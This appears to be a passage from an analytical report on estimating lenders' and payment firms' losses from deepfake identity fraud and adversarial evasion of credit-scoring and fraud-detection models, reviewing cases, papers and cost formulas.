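The best-known cases concern software that compares a face with an identity document and judges whether a live person is present. The most cited is an attack on a Chinese tax authority's facial recognition system. MITRE (2023), the US non-profit that runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, describes "losses of over $77 million" from the attack. AVID (2023), another public database, credits the case to a security team at the payment company Ant Group and states that two people fraudulently collected $77 million.

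Two reports closer to the prosecutors, South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* and Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, give 500 million yuan ($76.2 million) as the total value of the false tax invoices that the group issued. The Post adds that the group issued them through a shell company. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* cites the Post but writes that the pair "netted" the sum.

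An invoice's face value differs from both the seller's income and the state's loss. Even if every client had deducted the full amount from profits taxed at China's standard rate of 25%, the lost tax would have been 125 million yuan. The sellers' income would have been their fees, which do not appear in any of these accounts. It is well attested that the group passed the face check as other people, using videos made from purchased photographs. Yuan (2021), a reporter for a Shanghai newspaper, adds that the group helped others get past checks in payment and government apps, and that the conviction was for misusing personal information. Someone searching court records for attacks on AI, or even for tax fraud, could therefore easily miss the case.

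Two Hong Kong cases involve lenders and banks directly. In 2023 police arrested six people who had applied for loans with stolen identity cards and altered images of faces. Lo's *Hong Kong police arrest 6 in crackdown on fraud syndicate* reports at least 20 applications that used altered images, of which one succeeded, for HK$70,000. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* reports up to 90 applications and four loans. Both counts can be right if most applications never reached a face check, and the deepfakes may then account for only HK$70,000 of the HK$200,000. At one success in 20, an attempt brought in HK$3,500 (about $450) on average. Biometric Update reports that online services that defeat face checks cost 30 to 250 yuan (about $5 to $38), so an attack that usually fails could still be profitable, depending on the cost of the stolen cards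 and false documents.

A second Hong Kong group, active from September 2024 to April 2025, had far more success at opening accounts. According to The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22*, it submitted 23 applications with altered identity photographs and opened 19 accounts. The case comes with three sums of money:

- HK$190 million passed through the group's dummy accounts. South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos* reports this as the sum that police suspect the group of laundering.
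- HK$1.68 million is what victims lost in 14 linked frauds, such as telephone scams, in which the criminals deceived people.
- About HK$220,000 is the value of the loans and credit cards that the group applied for.

Only the last figure could be a direct lending loss from deceiving the checks, and only to the extent that lenders approved the applications. Using the largest figure would overstate that loss more than 800-fold.

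In India, police in Ahmedabad broke up a gang that passed face checks linked to Aadhaar, the national identity system, and then borrowed in the victims' names. NDTV's *Interstate Gang Used Deepfakes To Commit Aadhaar Loan Fraud, Busted* reports that the gang checked its targets' creditworthiness beforehand. The lenders' credit models may therefore have correctly scored the victims, who weren't the people applying. Techlusive's *How AI deepfake scam used Aadhaar to take loans without victims knowing* (2026) reports that the loans were 25,000 to 50,000 rupees each and that the gang took 1 to 1.5 million rupees a year, which implies 20 to 60 loans a year. The case came to light because a businessman stopped receiving his bank's one-time passwords, not because a lender noticed. Republic World's *Google Gemini Misused in AI Deepfake Loan Scam* adds that one of the accused worked at a centre with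 access to the identity system, so the gang did not rely only on deceiving software.

### Deceived models, deceived people and missing cases

Deepfakes also deceive people, and the resulting losses can be much larger. A multinational company lost HK$200 million in 15 transfers after an employee joined a video call in which criminals impersonated every other participant (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024). No model made that decision, so an estimate of losses from model failure should exclude it. To classify a case, an assessor has to establish whether a person or a model gave the mistaken approval.

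Published facts are sometimes too incomplete to define the attack or failure. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster's cover* (2026) describes a man in Spain who tried 38 times to pass video identity checks as other people so that he could obtain digital signatures. The certificate company reported the suspicious requests. It isn't clear whether its staff or its software assessed the calls, and police haven't disclosed how many attempts succeeded.

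Catalogues also mix crimes with demonstrations. An ATLAS entry from December 2025 concerns deepfakes that defeat banks' remote identity checks, but *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) explains that the biometric firm iProov developed the scenario and carried it out itself in a test environment. The test shows that the attack is possible, but it can't count as an incident or a loss.

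Under-reporting distorts the record. Cases usually become public when police make arrests, so the record over-represents gangs that repeat themselves or make mistakes. Failed attempts seldom make the news, so published cases can't give a general success rate. Firms may also find out late. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, issued an alert on deepfakes aimed at financial institutions. According to The Paypers' summary, *FinCEN warns financial institutions of deepfake media fraud schemes*, institutions in most cases found the fakes when they re-examined a customer's account-opening documents, and a firm that never does so will record the loss as an ordinary bad debt.

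False information submitted to a credit model is even less visible. The Hong Kong group of 2023 also submitted false proofs of income, which would count as evasion if a model used the figures, but the case became known for its deepfakes. None of the criminal cases above involves poisoned training data or a gradient attack on a credit or fraud model. Such attacks may be rare, or nobody may recognise them, so estimating a yearly rate from public cases requires further assumptions.

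### A complete scenario for a consumer lender

The hypothetical lender below offers €10,000 unsecured loans online, refuses applicants whom its model scores above 9%, and pays brokers a commission. Its model is well calibrated when applicants tell the truth.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acts, and the gain | A broker who earns €300 per loan, and clients who would otherwise get no loan |
| Inputs and cost | Stated monthly income, raised from about €2,000 to €4,000. Debts and repayment history come from a credit bureau and stay true. The lie costs nothing unless the lender asks for proof, as it does for one application in ten |
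| Knowledge | No access to the model, but a rough idea from past clients of what income gets a loan |
| Frequency | 40 applications a month, one per client |
| Decision | Refusal becomes approval. Four applications fail the income check. Of the other 36, the false income brings 24 below the cut-off, though these clients' true default probability averages 15% |
| Discovery | Collections staff, after six months, when they compare missed payments by broker |

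By then the lender has made 144 loans, worth €1.44 million, that it would otherwise have refused, and the broker has earned €43,200. The €1.44 million is the amount exposed, but most of these borrowers will probably repay.

The most uncertain entries are the number of applications and the time to discovery, and the exposure grows in proportion to each. If the lender compared stated incomes across brokers every month, it might catch the scheme after 24 loans instead of 144. Comparing brokers would also help distinguish this attack from drift, since a downturn should raise missed payments among other brokers' clients too.

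## Estimating losses from wrong credit decisions

An attack on a credit model costs the lender money only if it changes a decision, either on whether to lend or on what interest rate to charge. The cost of each changed decision depends on whether the applicant repays. Some published estimates base this cost on the model's scores instead. The attacker has altered those scores, so the estimate can move in the opposite direction to the loss.

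### The point at which a lender should refuse

Suppose a lender earns $600 on a $10,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults. Wrongly refusing a good borrower then costs $600, and wrongly lending to one who defaults costs $6,000. The lender should refuse the loan if the probability of default is above $600 / ($600 + $6,000), or 9.1%. At that probability, ten borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and their ten profits of $600 just cover the $6,000 loss. If recoveries fell and a default cost $8,000, the threshold would fall to 7.0%.

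Much modelling software uses a cut-off of 50% unless the user changes it. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, from the documentation of the popular library scikit-learn, says this is most likely not the best choice. A 50% cut-off suits a lender only if both errors cost the same. With this cut-off, the lender above would approve applicants with a 40% default risk and lose an average of $2,040 on each.

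The $600 is easy to count inconsistently because it is a profit on one loan and a missed profit on another. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, criticises the costs supplied with a well-known set of German credit records: 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for approving a bad one, and 0 for either correct decision. No money changes hands when a bank refuses someone, so a refusal should cost the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Elkan imagines a bank with four customers, one for each combination of good or bad and approved or refused. The bank earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so its assets fall by 4. If it had lent to four good customers instead, its assets would have risen by 4, a difference of 8. The German costs total 6 in the first case and 0 in the second, a difference of only 6.

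Those costs still give the right threshold, one in six, and the right change in loss when the same people receive different decisions, as happens in an attack. They give the wrong difference in loss when an assessor compares groups with different shares of good borrowers, such as applicants before and after a recession. Counting the cash gained or lost on each applicant gives the right result in both cases.

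### Two hundred applicants who look safer than they are

Two hundred people, each with a true default risk of 30%, alter their applications to this lender. The model scores each of them at a 5% risk, and the lender approves them all. If they had applied honestly, the model would have scored them correctly and the lender would have refused them all.

| For the 200 applicants | Honest applications | Altered applications |
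|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 30% | 5% |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |
| Expected defaults on loans made | 0 | 60 |
| Expected realised loss from defaults | $0 | $360,000 |
| Profit on the loans repaid | $0 | $84,000 |
| Net result for the lender | $0 | −$276,000 |
| Model-implied loss | $360,000 | $60,000 |

The expected realised loss rises by $360,000, or by $276,000 after subtracting the interest from the 140 people who repay. The model-implied loss for the same people falls by $300,000, so an analyst who relied on that figure would conclude that the attack had made them safer. An assessor therefore has to compute losses from true outcomes and use the scores only to identify which decisions changed.

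If a lender calculates model-implied loss only for loans on its books, the 200 people add nothing before the attack and $60,000 after it. The figure now correctly rises, but by only a sixth of the true increase. The loans even look profitable, because at a 5% default rate they would earn the lender $54,000 after losses.

Sixty defaults is an average. If the borrowers default independently, the number will fall between 47 and 73 about 95% of the time, and the net loss between roughly $190,000 and $362,000. The range would be wider if the borrowers all depended on the same local economy.

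For a real portfolio, let $d_i$ be 1 if the lender approves applicant $i$ and 0 if it refuses. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the applicant would default, $L_i$ the loss on default and $M_i$ the profit on repayment. The attack then costs

$$\sum_i \left(d_i^{\,\text{attack}} - d_i^{\,\text{honest}}\right)\left[\,y_i L_i - (1-y_i)\,M_i\,\right].$$

The score affects this sum only when it changes a decision. For example, the scheme in which a broker inflated clients' incomes led to 144 loans of €10,000 to people with a 15% risk of default. With the same profit and loss per loan, the defaults cost €129,600 and the other borrowers bring in €73,440. The net loss is about €56,000, or 4% of the €1.44 million lent. If the €600 profit doesn't already account for the broker's commission, the loss rises to about €99,000.

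A lender that uses the score to set interest rates also loses money when a wrong score leads it to charge too little. To break even at a default probability $p$, it needs a profit of $6000\,p/(1-p)$ from each borrower who repays. That is $316 at 5% and $2,571 at 30%. A borrower with a 30% risk who fakes a 5% risk therefore pays about an eighth of the margin the lender needs to break even.

The hard part is finding the true outcomes, because old loan files record repayment only for people who received loans. The applicants with the most reason to cheat are those the lender would have refused if they had applied honestly. A researcher who tests attacks using data on past loans is therefore studying borrowers whom some lender had already approved, and who probably default less often than the people a successful attack would let in.

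### A 5% rise in expected loss

In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, published in December 2025, Baviskar trained a small neural network on credit-default data and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the network. The attacker could change each changeable input by up to 0.05 standard deviations. If annual incomes had a standard deviation of $60,000, the attacker could misstate income by up to $3,000.

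Baviskar used two standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that most increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes ten smaller steps within the same limit, recalculating the direction each time. PGD reduced AUC from 0.735 to 0.658 and accuracy from 81.3% to 74.3%. Portfolio expected loss rose from 15,071 to 15,841 units, or 5.1%, while value-at-risk rose by 2.0% and expected shortfall by 0.7%.

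This expected loss uses the model's own probabilities, so successful evasion by borrowers should have reduced it. It rose because the attack pushes every score away from the truth. Future defaulters look safer, but sound borrowers, who are usually far more numerous, look riskier. Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers will default regardless of their scores. The model gives these 20 a score of 40% and the 80 sound borrowers a score of 15%, for an average of 20%. An attack that moves every score five percentage points the wrong way raises the average to 23%, which increases the expected loss on equal loans by 15%. If only the future defaulters manipulate their scores, the average falls to 19%.

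Baviskar's calibration results fit this explanation, since under attack the higher predicted probabilities exceeded the actual default rates. The 5% therefore mostly measures sound borrowers making themselves look bad, which they have no reason to do. The realised loss could be larger or smaller. Baviskar reports more false negatives among high-risk accounts, the error that would cost a lender most, but gives no count from which to calculate the loss.

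The paper also tests adversarial training, which adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. The retrained model reached an AUC of 0.743 on unaltered inputs and 0.666 under attack. Both are slightly better than before, but the attack still lowers AUC by 0.077, the same drop as in the original model. The training recovered only about a tenth of the AUC lost to the attack. Calibration improved more, with the average gap between predicted and actual default rates under attack falling from about 8 percentage points to 3. Baviskar also reports a lower expected loss, but a model can achieve that by predicting lower default probabilities for everyone, even if no more borrowers repay.

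The paper's threshold formula swaps the two error costs, which would be correct if the score were a probability of repayment. The swap probably didn't affect Baviskar's results, because the program tried a range of thresholds and chose the one with the lowest cost.

### Is a model easier to fool in a stressed market?

In a second paper, Baviskar tested whether attacks do more damage when markets are stressed. The paper sorts loans that LendingClub issued in 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing. Loans from days with a VIX below 15 count as calm, those from days above 20 count as stressed, and the paper excludes the rest. Baviskar trained a separate model on each group, using a method that combines many decision trees, and used PGD to attack 2,000 test loans from each group.

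| | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in the group | 166,027 | 100,976 |
| Default rate in the test loans | 17.4% | 18.2% |
| AUC without attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUC under attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Fall in AUC | 0.0446 | 0.0877 |
| Expected loss per loan without attack | $157.12 | $161.80 |
| Expected loss per loan under attack | $491.03 | $481.85 |
| Rise in expected loss | 212.5% | 197.8% |

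AUC fell 1.97 times as much in the stressed group, but the results don't support Baviskar's conclusion that market stress nearly doubles the effect of an attack.

Baviskar's AUC of 1.0000 means that the model ranked every future defaulter above every sound borrower, which no lender can do from an application form. Baviskar attributes it to inputs that separate the two groups well and treats it as a clean baseline. It's more likely that the inputs revealed which loans had defaulted. *LendingClub Out-of-Time Default Prediction* (2026), by the AI company K-Dense, explains that the public LendingClub file mixes facts known at the time of the application with dozens of fields that LendingClub updated later, such as total payments and money recovered after default. In a separate summary of its analysis, K-Dense reports removing 38 such fields and reaching an AUC of 0.708 on loans from 2015. Shoeibi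 and colleagues reached about 0.65 on loans from 2013 and 2016. If Baviskar's models used the later fields, the attack altered records of payments made after the lending decision, which no applicant could do.

The rise in expected loss again comes from sound borrowers. Without the attack, the scores are almost perfect, so the average score must be close to the default rate of 17.4%. If loan size is unrelated to the score, a tripling of expected loss means the average score rose to about 54%, although the number of defaults did not change. At a score cut-off of 0.50, the attacked calm model wrongly flagged half of the sound borrowers and missed only 2.3% of the defaulters. The dollar figures are also oddly low, since an average loss of $157 at a default rate of 17.4% implies about $900 per default, a small fraction of a typical LendingClub loan.

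Even if the dollar figures are right, they show no extra damage under stress. Expected loss rose by $333.91 per loan in the calm group and by $320.05 in the stressed one. Baviskar acknowledges the similarity and suggests that slightly smaller exposures offset the greater fragility. Value-at-risk barely moved in either group, which Baviskar takes to mean that the attack mainly shifts average losses. But the reported value-at-risk of 0.4477 is what a score of 99.5% multiplied by a loss share of 45% would give. If it was calculated that way, it could barely rise because it was already near its maximum.

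Baviskar's strongest evidence for the effect of stress is a table of miss rates (the share of defaulters a model fails to flag), but the table's labels cannot be right. The three policies are labelled as flagging the riskiest 10%, 50% and 5% of loans. Of the 2,000 calm test loans, 348 default. Flagging the riskiest 10% means flagging 200 loans, so even a perfect model would miss 148 defaulters, or 43%, but the table gives 2.9%. Flagging the riskiest 5% would miss at least 71%, but the table gives 4.3%.

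The miss rates fit score cut-offs of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.95. Before the attack, the models at the 0.50 cut-off missed 3 of 348 defaulters in the calm group and 6 of 364 in the stressed group. The reported accuracies of 99.85% and 99.70% imply the same numbers of errors.

Read this way, the table gives a rough estimate of realised loss. At a cut-off of 0.50, the attack made the calm model miss about 5 more defaulters and the stressed model about 15 more. At $6,000 each, that is $15 per test loan in calm markets and $45 under stress, which is consistent with Baviskar. But the comparison uses very few loans, and neither year contained a US recession. The difference also almost disappears at the other two cut-offs, with 15 more missed defaulters for both models at 0.90, and 15 against 17 at 0.95. The calm model was trained on 64% more loans, which may have made it less vulnerable to the attack regardless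 of the market.

A recession can increase a lender's losses from attacks even if the model is no easier to fool. Suppose the true default risk among the 200 applicants with altered applications rises from 30% to 40%, and the loss per default rises from $6,000 to $7,000. The net loss grows from $276,000 to $488,000, although the scores and decisions are the same.

### Attacks limited to what applicants can change

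*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real applicant's situation. It studies peer-to-peer lending, in which a website matches borrowers with people willing to fund them. The attacker may change only income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on credit cards and similar accounts, the share of the credit limit in use, the purpose of the loan and the postcode. The researchers used FGSM and PGD to make future defaulters look like people who repay, as a dishonest applicant would want.

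The study also included two other attacks. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves an applicant across the model's cut-off. "Salt and pepper" crudely corrupts the data by setting some values to their minimum or maximum and swapping some categories. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs, on about 62,600 LendingClub loans. The study does not report monetary losses, so the last column applies this section's costs of $6,000 for each extra defaulter approved and $600 for each extra sound borrower refused.

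| Applications | AUC | Defaulters caught | Extra defaulters approved | Extra sound borrowers refused | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.904 | 75.8% | | | |
| Salt and pepper | 0.861 | 73.7% | about 250 | about 1,600 | $2.5 million |
| FGSM or PGD | 0.862 | 65.0% | 1,335 | 0 | $8.0 million |
| DeepFool | 0.870 | 56.2% | 2,411 | 0 | $14.5 million |

Across the three kinds of attack, the lender loses more where AUC falls less. DeepFool leaves the highest AUC but costs the lender the most, because it moves defaulters just far enough to get a loan and otherwise barely changes how applicants are ranked. Salt and pepper leaves the lowest AUC because it scrambles everyone's records, but it changes few of the decisions that cost the lender most. FGSM and PGD give identical results because the most effective direction in which to change the inputs is constant in a linear model, so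 PGD's many small steps end where FGSM's one large step does.

These sums are upper limits for this dataset, since they assume that everyone who later defaulted had cheated. If one defaulter in twenty had, the FGSM attack would cost about $400,000. The share who cheated is unknown and affects the estimate more than the choice of attack does. The attacks also allow large lies. An applicant could change a value by a tenth of its full range, and incomes in the raw data run up to $8.7 million. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values first but don't state a limit for income. Even with a limit of $250,000, an applicant could have added $25,000. They acknowledge that their attacks leave out lenders' checks and borrowers' incentives.

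Leakage may also have inflated the AUC of 0.904, which is far above the 0.708 that K-Dense obtained without leaked fields. The researchers dropped the loan's issue date to prevent leakage, but another input, possibly the postcode, may still reveal the outcome. When they repeated the study on loans from Prosper, another lending site, they used the borrower's state instead of the postcode, and AUC without an attack was only 0.70 to 0.71. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so leakage is only a suspicion. The attacks did more harm on Prosper's loans, where DeepFool lowered the neural network's AUC from 0.698 to 0.545, close to random guessing.

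Adversarial training seems to work almost too well in this study. After training on FGSM examples, logistic regression caught 86.8% of defaulters under an FGSM attack, more than the 75.8% the original model caught without an attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts the changeable inputs by a fixed amount, and the model learns to recognise the shift. The attack left sound borrowers' decisions unchanged, so in the experiment a shifted record was a strong sign of a future defaulter. In practice, sound applicants exaggerate too, and applicants who lie don't all change their figures by the same amount. The gain was smaller against DeepFool, where the same model caught 74.5%, and the training gave no protection against the salt and pepper attack. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more even results, with 83.4% caught under FGSM and 75.9% under DeepFool.

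The researchers also report that such training need not reduce performance on honest applications. In their example, FGSM training raised the accuracy of a transformer, a more complex kind of neural network, from 82.4% to 84.6%. But accuracy counts rejecting a sound borrower and approving a defaulter as equal errors. The retrained model approved about 2,300 more sound borrowers, worth $1.4 million in profit, and about 920 more defaulters, who would cost $5.5 million. At these costs the lender would be $4.1 million worse off even without an attack. It could probably avoid most of that loss by lowering the cut-off, since the model's ranking of applicants had hardly changed.

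An experiment's results can depend more on how it enforces the rules for a valid record than on anything else. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) varied this enforcement while attacking the same kind of neural network on LendingClub data, with the same limit on the size of each change. In one version, the attack ignored the links between inputs, and the researchers then discarded impossible records, such as those in which the monthly instalment didn't match the loan's amount, interest rate and term. On average, 3.7 changed decisions survived. In another version, the attack kept to those links from the start and altered only what a borrower controls, and it changed 2,832.3 decisions. If every changed decision were a loan to a defaulter, which the benchmark doesn't establish, the loss would be about $22,000 in the first version and $17 million in the second. The first figure shows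 only that an attack that ignores the links produces mostly impossible records. An estimate of losses needs the second kind of test, with the lender's own checks added to the rules.

### Estimates based on returns and repayment

A few researchers measure financial results. Ghamizi and colleagues counted the money a bank lost to altered overdraft applications. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, studied models that read the loan descriptions borrowers write. Small changes in wording that kept the meaning could substantially alter the model's output, and so the price of the loan. Their economic analysis found that training models to resist such changes reduces mispricing and improves outcomes for all parties, although a borrower who would have got a cheaper loan by rewording the description is almost certainly worse off.

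The most useful figures come from *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* by Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024, revised January 2026). They used 231,144 loan requests posted on Prosper in 2007 and 2008, before borrowers could use chatbots to write them. Lenders funded 19,484 of the requests, and 35.3% of those loans defaulted. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the descriptions, as a borrower who wanted a loan might, and trained a model to imitate lenders' decisions using the text and the financial data. They then compared the decisions with what borrowers had repaid. Because repayment was known only for funded loans, they also corrected statistically for how lenders had selected them.

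When the simulated lenders kept making decisions as before, their return on investment fell from 23.9% to 14.5%. The share of bad loans that received funding more than doubled, rising by 8.31 percentage points. The paper calls these loans false positives, apparently because it treats funding as the positive result. The rewritten descriptions resembled one another, which made it harder to tell good borrowers from bad. Many of the borrowers may not have lied, so this case is milder than that of the 200 applicants, but it harms the lender in the same way, by leading it to make loans it would not have made based on the original text.

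Cong and colleagues then let the lenders adapt by retraining the model on a mixture of old and rewritten requests. The model relied more on financial data, and the return recovered to 20.6%. On $1 million of lending, the rewriting costs $94,000 if lenders never adapt and $33,000 if they do. An estimate that assumes lenders don't adapt would therefore overstate the lasting loss almost threefold, though it may be about right for the months before they notice the rewriting.

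The returns look high for a market in which more than a third of loans defaulted, so the size of the fall in returns is probably more informative than their levels. Prosper's lenders at the time were individuals bidding on one another's loans, and the site no longer uses borrowers' descriptions. A bank that gives little weight to free text would lose much less from rewritten descriptions, and false incomes would be a greater risk.

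## Estimating losses when fraud detection is evaded

A payment firm's model has to score every card payment or transfer within milliseconds, whereas a lender decides on each applicant once and has months to see who repays. Nearly all the payments are legitimate, the amounts run from a few dollars to many thousands, and analysts have time to review only a small share of them. A fraudster whose payment is refused can try again minutes later with another card, so the number of attempts depends partly on the results of earlier ones.

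A firm may stop fewer frauds than its model flags, because analysts may not review every alert in time. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud on Pix, the Brazilian central bank's instant payment system, which handles 5.94 billion payments a month. A bank may hold a suspicious Pix payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and if no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through. Under one fixed rule for raising alerts, 52% of the alerts in the simulation expired this way. Scheduling the same number of analyst hours to match when alerts arrive reduced this to 2%. A loss estimate based only on the share of frauds the model flags would be the same in both cases.

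### Adding up amounts instead of errors

Suppose a firm faces 2,000 attempted frauds a month, of which 1,900 are for $100 and 100 are for $3,100. They total $500,000, an average of $250 each, and the firm catches 80% of each kind. If it starts to miss another 400 of the small frauds, its catch rate falls to 60% and it loses an extra $40,000 a month. If it instead misses the 80 large frauds it used to catch, its catch rate falls only to 76%, but it loses an extra $248,000 a month.

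An assessor therefore has to add up the missed frauds by amount, and include what the firm spends on stopping the others:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{missed frauds}} A_i\,(1-r_i) \;+\; h\,D \;+\; k\,R.$$

Here $A_i$ is the amount of a missed fraud and $r_i$ is the share the firm recovers. $D$ is the number of honest payments the firm declines, each costing $h$, and $R$ is the number of reviews, each costing $k$. The cost of an attack is this total with the attack minus the total without it.

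Amounts also matter in choosing which payments analysts should review. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, tested this on 118,108 payments from IEEE-CIS, a public collection of real online card payments. If analysts review the 1% of payments with the highest fraud scores, those payments contain 18.8% of all the money in fraudulent payments. Ranking by score times amount raises this to 38.4%, but fraud's share of the money analysts hold up falls from 89% to 33%, so most of that money belongs to honest customers. Ranking by score times the square root of the amount is a compromise that covers 33.5% of the fraudulent money. Wu also tried giving large frauds more weight when training the model, which helped much less.

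### A million payments a month

A hypothetical firm handles a million payments a month, of which 2,000 (0.2%) are fraudulent, at $250 each. If its model catches 80% of the frauds, the firm misses 400 and loses $100,000 a month. If fraudsters then learn to evade the model and the share caught falls to 60%, the firm misses another 400 frauds and loses another $100,000 a month.

The firm can restore its catch rate by lowering the score at which it declines a payment. Suppose this wrongly declines another 0.5% of the 998,000 honest payments, at $8 each for lost fees, customer service calls and customers who leave. These 4,990 declines cost about $40,000, so the attack now costs the firm that much a month instead of $100,000. Adding the two figures for the same month would count the damage twice. But a firm that took two months to react would lose $200,000 before the $40,000 monthly cost began.

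| | Attempted frauds | Share caught | Fraud losses | Cost of extra wrong declines | Increase over a normal month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 2,000 | 80% | $100,000 | $0 | |
| Evasion | 2,000 | 60% | $200,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Evasion, stricter threshold | 2,000 | 80% | $100,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Evasion, twice the attempts | 4,000 | 60% | $400,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Evasion, twice the attempts, stricter threshold | 4,000 | 80% | $200,000 | $40,000 | $140,000 |

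The number of attempts is unlikely to stay at 2,000. An attempt brings in $50 on average when the firm catches 80% of frauds, and $100 when it catches 60%. If each attempt costs the fraudster $40 in stolen card details and labour, the profit per attempt rises from $10 to $60. This gives fraudsters a strong reason to send more payments, and others may join them. If attempts double, the extra loss is $300,000, three times the estimate that held the volume fixed. Once the firm tightens its threshold, the profit per attempt falls back to $10, and some of the fraudsters may move to a competitor.

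The $8 cost of a wrong decline is the least certain number in this example. The stricter threshold is worthwhile only if a wrong decline costs less than about $20, because at $20 each, the 4,990 wrong declines would cost as much as the 400 frauds. Published figures don't establish the actual cost. Zeimarani and colleagues use R$50 plus 2% of the payment, or about R$58 on the average Pix payment of R$414, but they label this an assumption.

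*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) argues that a wrong decline can cost more than a fraud, because the customer may stop using the card. Its detector accordingly raises few false alarms. It wrongly flagged 190 honest payments and caught 1,141 of 4,064 frauds (28%), apparently on the same payments that Wu used, since the totals match. Whether this trade-off saves money depends on how many customers leave after a wrong decline. If a customer is worth $400 in future profit and one in 50 leaves, a wrong decline costs $8 on average. It would cost more than a $250 fraud only if over 62.5% of customers left, which is hard to believe, but it would cost more than a $20 fraud if just over 5% left.

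This suggests that the threshold should depend on the amount. By the same reasoning as for loans, the firm should decline a payment of amount $A$ when the probability of fraud exceeds $h/(h+A)$. With $h$ at $8, the threshold is 29% for a $20 payment, 3% for a $250 payment and 0.3% for a $3,100 payment. When the probabilities are small, this is nearly the same as declining when the probability times the amount exceeds $8, which is close to Wu's ranking. But the rule needs calibrated probabilities, and Wu's scores were not calibrated. The best setting also changes with staffing. *FraudFox* (2026), which describes a detection system in use in online retail, works out a set of good settings in advance so that the firm can switch when it gains or loses investigators.

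### How payment fraud differs from fooling an image classifier

Most attack methods come from research on images, where an attacker changes a photograph too slightly for a person to notice and can often test many versions on the model before using one. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that little of this applies to card fraud. A fraudster can choose the amount freely and has no original payment to stay close to. The payment can also look odd to a person, because investigators see only the few payments that the system ranks as most suspicious. But every test is a real payment, so the fraudster risks losing the use of a card.

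Fraudsters also have limited time to learn what evades detection. In their 2023 paper on real-world fraud detection, Lunghi and colleagues note that automatic checks limit how often anyone can use a card, which slows down learning. The firm may also update its model to keep up with customers' habits, so a pattern that worked last week may fail today. (Updates also let a gang poison the model, which is a slower kind of attack.) A gang with an unlimited supply of cards could avoid most of these obstacles by testing each card once, ignoring whether investigators later blocked it, and finishing before the model changed.

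### Attacks on inputs that fraudsters can't set

Some striking results come from attacks that no fraudster could carry out. In the experiment behind the 94% transfer rate mentioned earlier, *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, 492 of them fraudulent, and gave the attacker full access to a logistic regression model. The attack cut the share of frauds caught from 92% to 56%.

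Nearly all of the dataset's inputs are 28 anonymous numbers, made by mixing the original payment details. In the one altered fraud that Fok and colleagues print in full, the attack changed each of these numbers by 2.2, taking one from −0.15 to −2.35. It also changed the payment time by 2.2 seconds and lowered the amount from 19.73 to 17.53. The attack thus barely changed the two inputs that a fraudster can choose and made large changes to inputs that a fraudster can't set directly, so the fall in the catch rate is evidence about the model but can't be turned into a loss.

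*FraudBench* measured how much difference such restrictions make. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on the IEEE-CIS payments and tracked average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when frauds rank above honest payments. An unrestricted attack cut it from 0.433 to 0.075, but all the altered records were invalid. Some described a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard. When the attack had to keep such categories valid, it changed an average of 93.7 decisions with valid records. When it was also limited to fields the attacker controlled, it changed 4.3, and average precision was 0.412, close to the 0.433 without an attack.

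On loan applications, the attack still changed thousands of decisions under the same kind of restriction, probably because a credit model relies heavily on what borrowers report, while a card fraud model relies more on information that the firm computes or holds itself. The card result is encouraging for issuers, but 4.3 shouldn't be taken as a general success rate. The researchers call their restriction conservative. They limited the attack by the size of each change in standardised units and left limits based on the fraudster's costs and profits to future work.

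### An experiment that counted the money

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) contains the fullest attempt to measure stolen money. The researchers used two sets of real transfers from one banking group, about 549,000 from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. The data contained no frauds, so they added invented ones designed with the bank's experts. They assumed the bank could inspect the riskiest 1% of transfers.

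The attacker has malware on the victims' devices and can see a month of each victim's transfers. The attacker trains a substitute detector, tests possible amounts and times on it, and sends only the transfers it does not flag. In the table, the attacker knows nothing about the bank's detector and trains the substitute on the older data. The attacker aims for either 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 victims or five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 victims. Both plans involve 1,600 frauds, worth €4 million in the first plan and €24 million in the second. BankSealer is the system the bank was using at the time.

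| Detector | Invented frauds caught without evasion | €2,500 frauds that evade | Money stolen | €15,000 frauds that evade | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 63% | €0.65 million | 62% | €8.08 million |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85% | €1.59 million | 88% | €13.95 million |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 100% | €2.33 million | 98% | €16.19 million |
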